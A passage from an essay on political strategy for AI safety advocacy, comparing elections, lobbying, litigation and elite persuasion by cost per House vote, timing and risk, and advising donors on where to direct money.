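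Deterrence varies by ten votes across the table and selection by less than one, so better estimates of the cost of a vote, which Dickens wanted most, would barely narrow the range of totals. If fear of AI safety groups changes nobody's behavior, deterrence is zero and the middle case falls to about a quarter of a vote. Reliable evidence on deterrence would help donors more than another study of advertising.

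### The four routes side by side

The costs below are rough, and only the first column has a price per unit of political change.

| | Elections | Lobbying | Litigation | Elite persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million to $32 million per expected House seat | Under $200,000 a year for an average citizen group around 2000 | About $1.1 million in legal fees for *Heller*, probably far more against a large company | Very roughly $10,000 per member of Congress briefed |
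| Time to effect | Up to two years, then a new Congress | Days to stop a bill, years to pass one | About 2 to 10 years | Months to win supporters, years to get a law |
| Strength of evidence | Good on votes, poor on deterrence | Fair, and better for blocking bills than for passing them | Good for past injuries, none for future catastrophes | Good for legislators' own staff, weak for outsiders |
| Ceiling | About one House seat per election, or several votes if deterrence works | A strong law, if the president doesn't resist | Damages and new rules for the companies sued | A few able sponsors |
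| Main way to fail | The candidate loses, or votes as the rival would have | Companies weaken or block the bill | The court finds no injury, or Congress protects the industry | Supporters give in to pressure or lose their seats |
| Risk of backlash or of tying the issue to one party | High | Low if the group works with both parties | Moderate, lower when attorneys general of both parties sue | Low |

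The figure for persuasion comes from ControlAI's work in Congress. At an assumed $200,000 per full-time employee per year, briefing 18 members cost $180,000, or $10,000 each.

With $400,000, an organization could brief 40 members at that rate. Spending it on television in a contested primary gains 0.067 of a seat in the middle case, or 0.02 of a vote. Briefings would match that if they changed the vote of one in every 2,000 members briefed. Camp and colleagues found no effect from outside lobbyists, but the experiments were much too small to rule out an effect of that size.

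The comparison somewhat undervalues elections. A new member may vote on AI for a decade, while a briefed member may forget the briefing or hear a more persuasive one from a company. The first members who agree to a meeting are also the easiest to persuade, and Congress has only 535 members, so a briefing campaign soon runs out of people to brief. Still, the gap is so large that elections are hard to justify by votes alone, and the case for them depends on sponsors and deterrence.

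Neyman knew most of these arguments and still preferred giving to Bores, guessing that electing Bores would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. At the launch-day price, $8.5 million would buy one expected seat. The same money could create about ten careers in AI governance, but Neyman thought those would probably achieve substantially less. The next-best political use of money was building relationships with members already in Congress, which was worth roughly a third to a half as much as giving to Bores.

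In a later post, Neyman rated December 2025 gifts to Bores about 25 times as valuable as gifts to standard AI safety charities, or about 10 times for donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover. These multiples depend mostly on how much one legislator can change, which Dickens has put off checking. Neyman also estimated them before it was known that voters would choose Lasher, another supporter of the RAISE Act, if they rejected Bores. If Lasher turns out to do half of what Bores would have done, the multiples fall by half.

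### How the routes help and hinder each other

A federal law has to clear several stages, so the value of each kind of work depends on how well the others are going. Suppose a good bill has a 90% chance of finding a capable sponsor, a 60% chance of passing the House, a 20% chance of passing the Senate and a 40% chance of getting the president's signature. Its overall chance of becoming law is 4.3%. Adding ten percentage points to the House chance raises that to 5.0%, adding them to the signature chance raises it to 5.4%, and adding them to the Senate chance raises it to 6.5%.

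Under these assumptions, the same gain is worth about three times as much in the Senate as in the House, but most of the 2026 election money went to House races. If Democrats held 62 Senate seats and Trump were still president, the president's signature would be the least likely step, and advocates would do best to focus on the White House.

Persuasion wins the sponsors that lobbyists need, lobbying produces the disclosure laws that lawyers can enforce, and lawsuits uncover documents that help persuade undecided senators. Different organizations can do each job and still help one another without coordinating closely.

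Campaign work can help a group's lobbying by getting its donors meetings, or hurt it by making the group look partisan. In the middle case above, the whole gain from selection is 0.26 of a House vote, which raises a close bill's chance of passing the House by about 0.26 percentage points. If one Republican senator refuses to work with an AI safety group because it attacked a colleague, the bill's chance in the Senate can fall by up to 7 points. A network that targets Republicans in general elections should therefore expect to lose more than it gains, unless its attacks frighten several members or it keeps its lobbyists well apart from its campaigns.

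### Which route deserves the next dollar

In early 2027, lobbying looks like the best use of advocates' money. The new Congress starts with three serious AI bills, the next primaries are about a year away, and Hashim thinks the Democratic victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely. When a bill is likely to move, a lawyer who can fix a clause may change what the law does for years. This assumes Trump would sign a safety bill. If he opposes all of them, lobbying money is best spent on stopping Congress from overriding state laws.

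Persuasion is the better use of the money if about four to ten Republican senators are undecided. A few staff could brief all of them in a month, so the constraint is finding people those senators trust, such as former military officers or conservative state officials. More money would add little after those meetings.

A lawsuit is the better choice when someone has already suffered an injury that resembles the feared catastrophe on a small scale, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. Funding one is less worthwhile when a state attorney general is already suing over the same facts, because the state pays. Funders could then pay technical experts to help the state seek useful safety measures in a settlement, at much lower cost than a new lawsuit.

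Elections are the best option under a narrower set of assumptions. They are a donor's best choice if a safe seat is open, little outside money has arrived, voters have elected the candidate before, and the likely winner otherwise would ignore AI safety. The table's best primary case, $3 million per expected seat, applies to races like this. Elections are also the best choice for a donor who believes that deterrence is worth five votes or more, though the money is then better spent on a few highly visible primaries than spread over 17 races. The 2026 results don't rule out that belief, but they give it little support.

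The choice also depends on who is giving. Charities cannot legally give to candidates. *Coming around to political donations*, written by a donor who had supported both Carrick Flynn and Bores, argues that individual gifts are therefore unusually valuable. Very rich donors face the same low limits as everyone else when they give directly to a campaign, and much of the money expected from Anthropic's staff is in charitable accounts.

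According to Smith, the median candidate for an open House seat who raises substantial money has only 28 donors who give the maximum. If fifty people each gave $3,500 on launch day, the $175,000 would add about two percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning, at Neyman's launch-day price. The candidate would also have a reason to learn what those donors want. A person with $3,500 can do little with it in a lobbying campaign, so early gifts to a few well-chosen candidates may be the best option for individuals, even if a foundation should put its next million dollars into lobbying.

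These gifts are public record, and the price per point leaves out the harm this can do to a donor's career. Neyman thinks the current administration has probably held donations to Democrats against some applicants for federal jobs. Neyman estimates that giving $7,000 to Bores was still worthwhile for most technical AI safety researchers, but a close call for people working on AI governance, who are the most likely to want a government job later.
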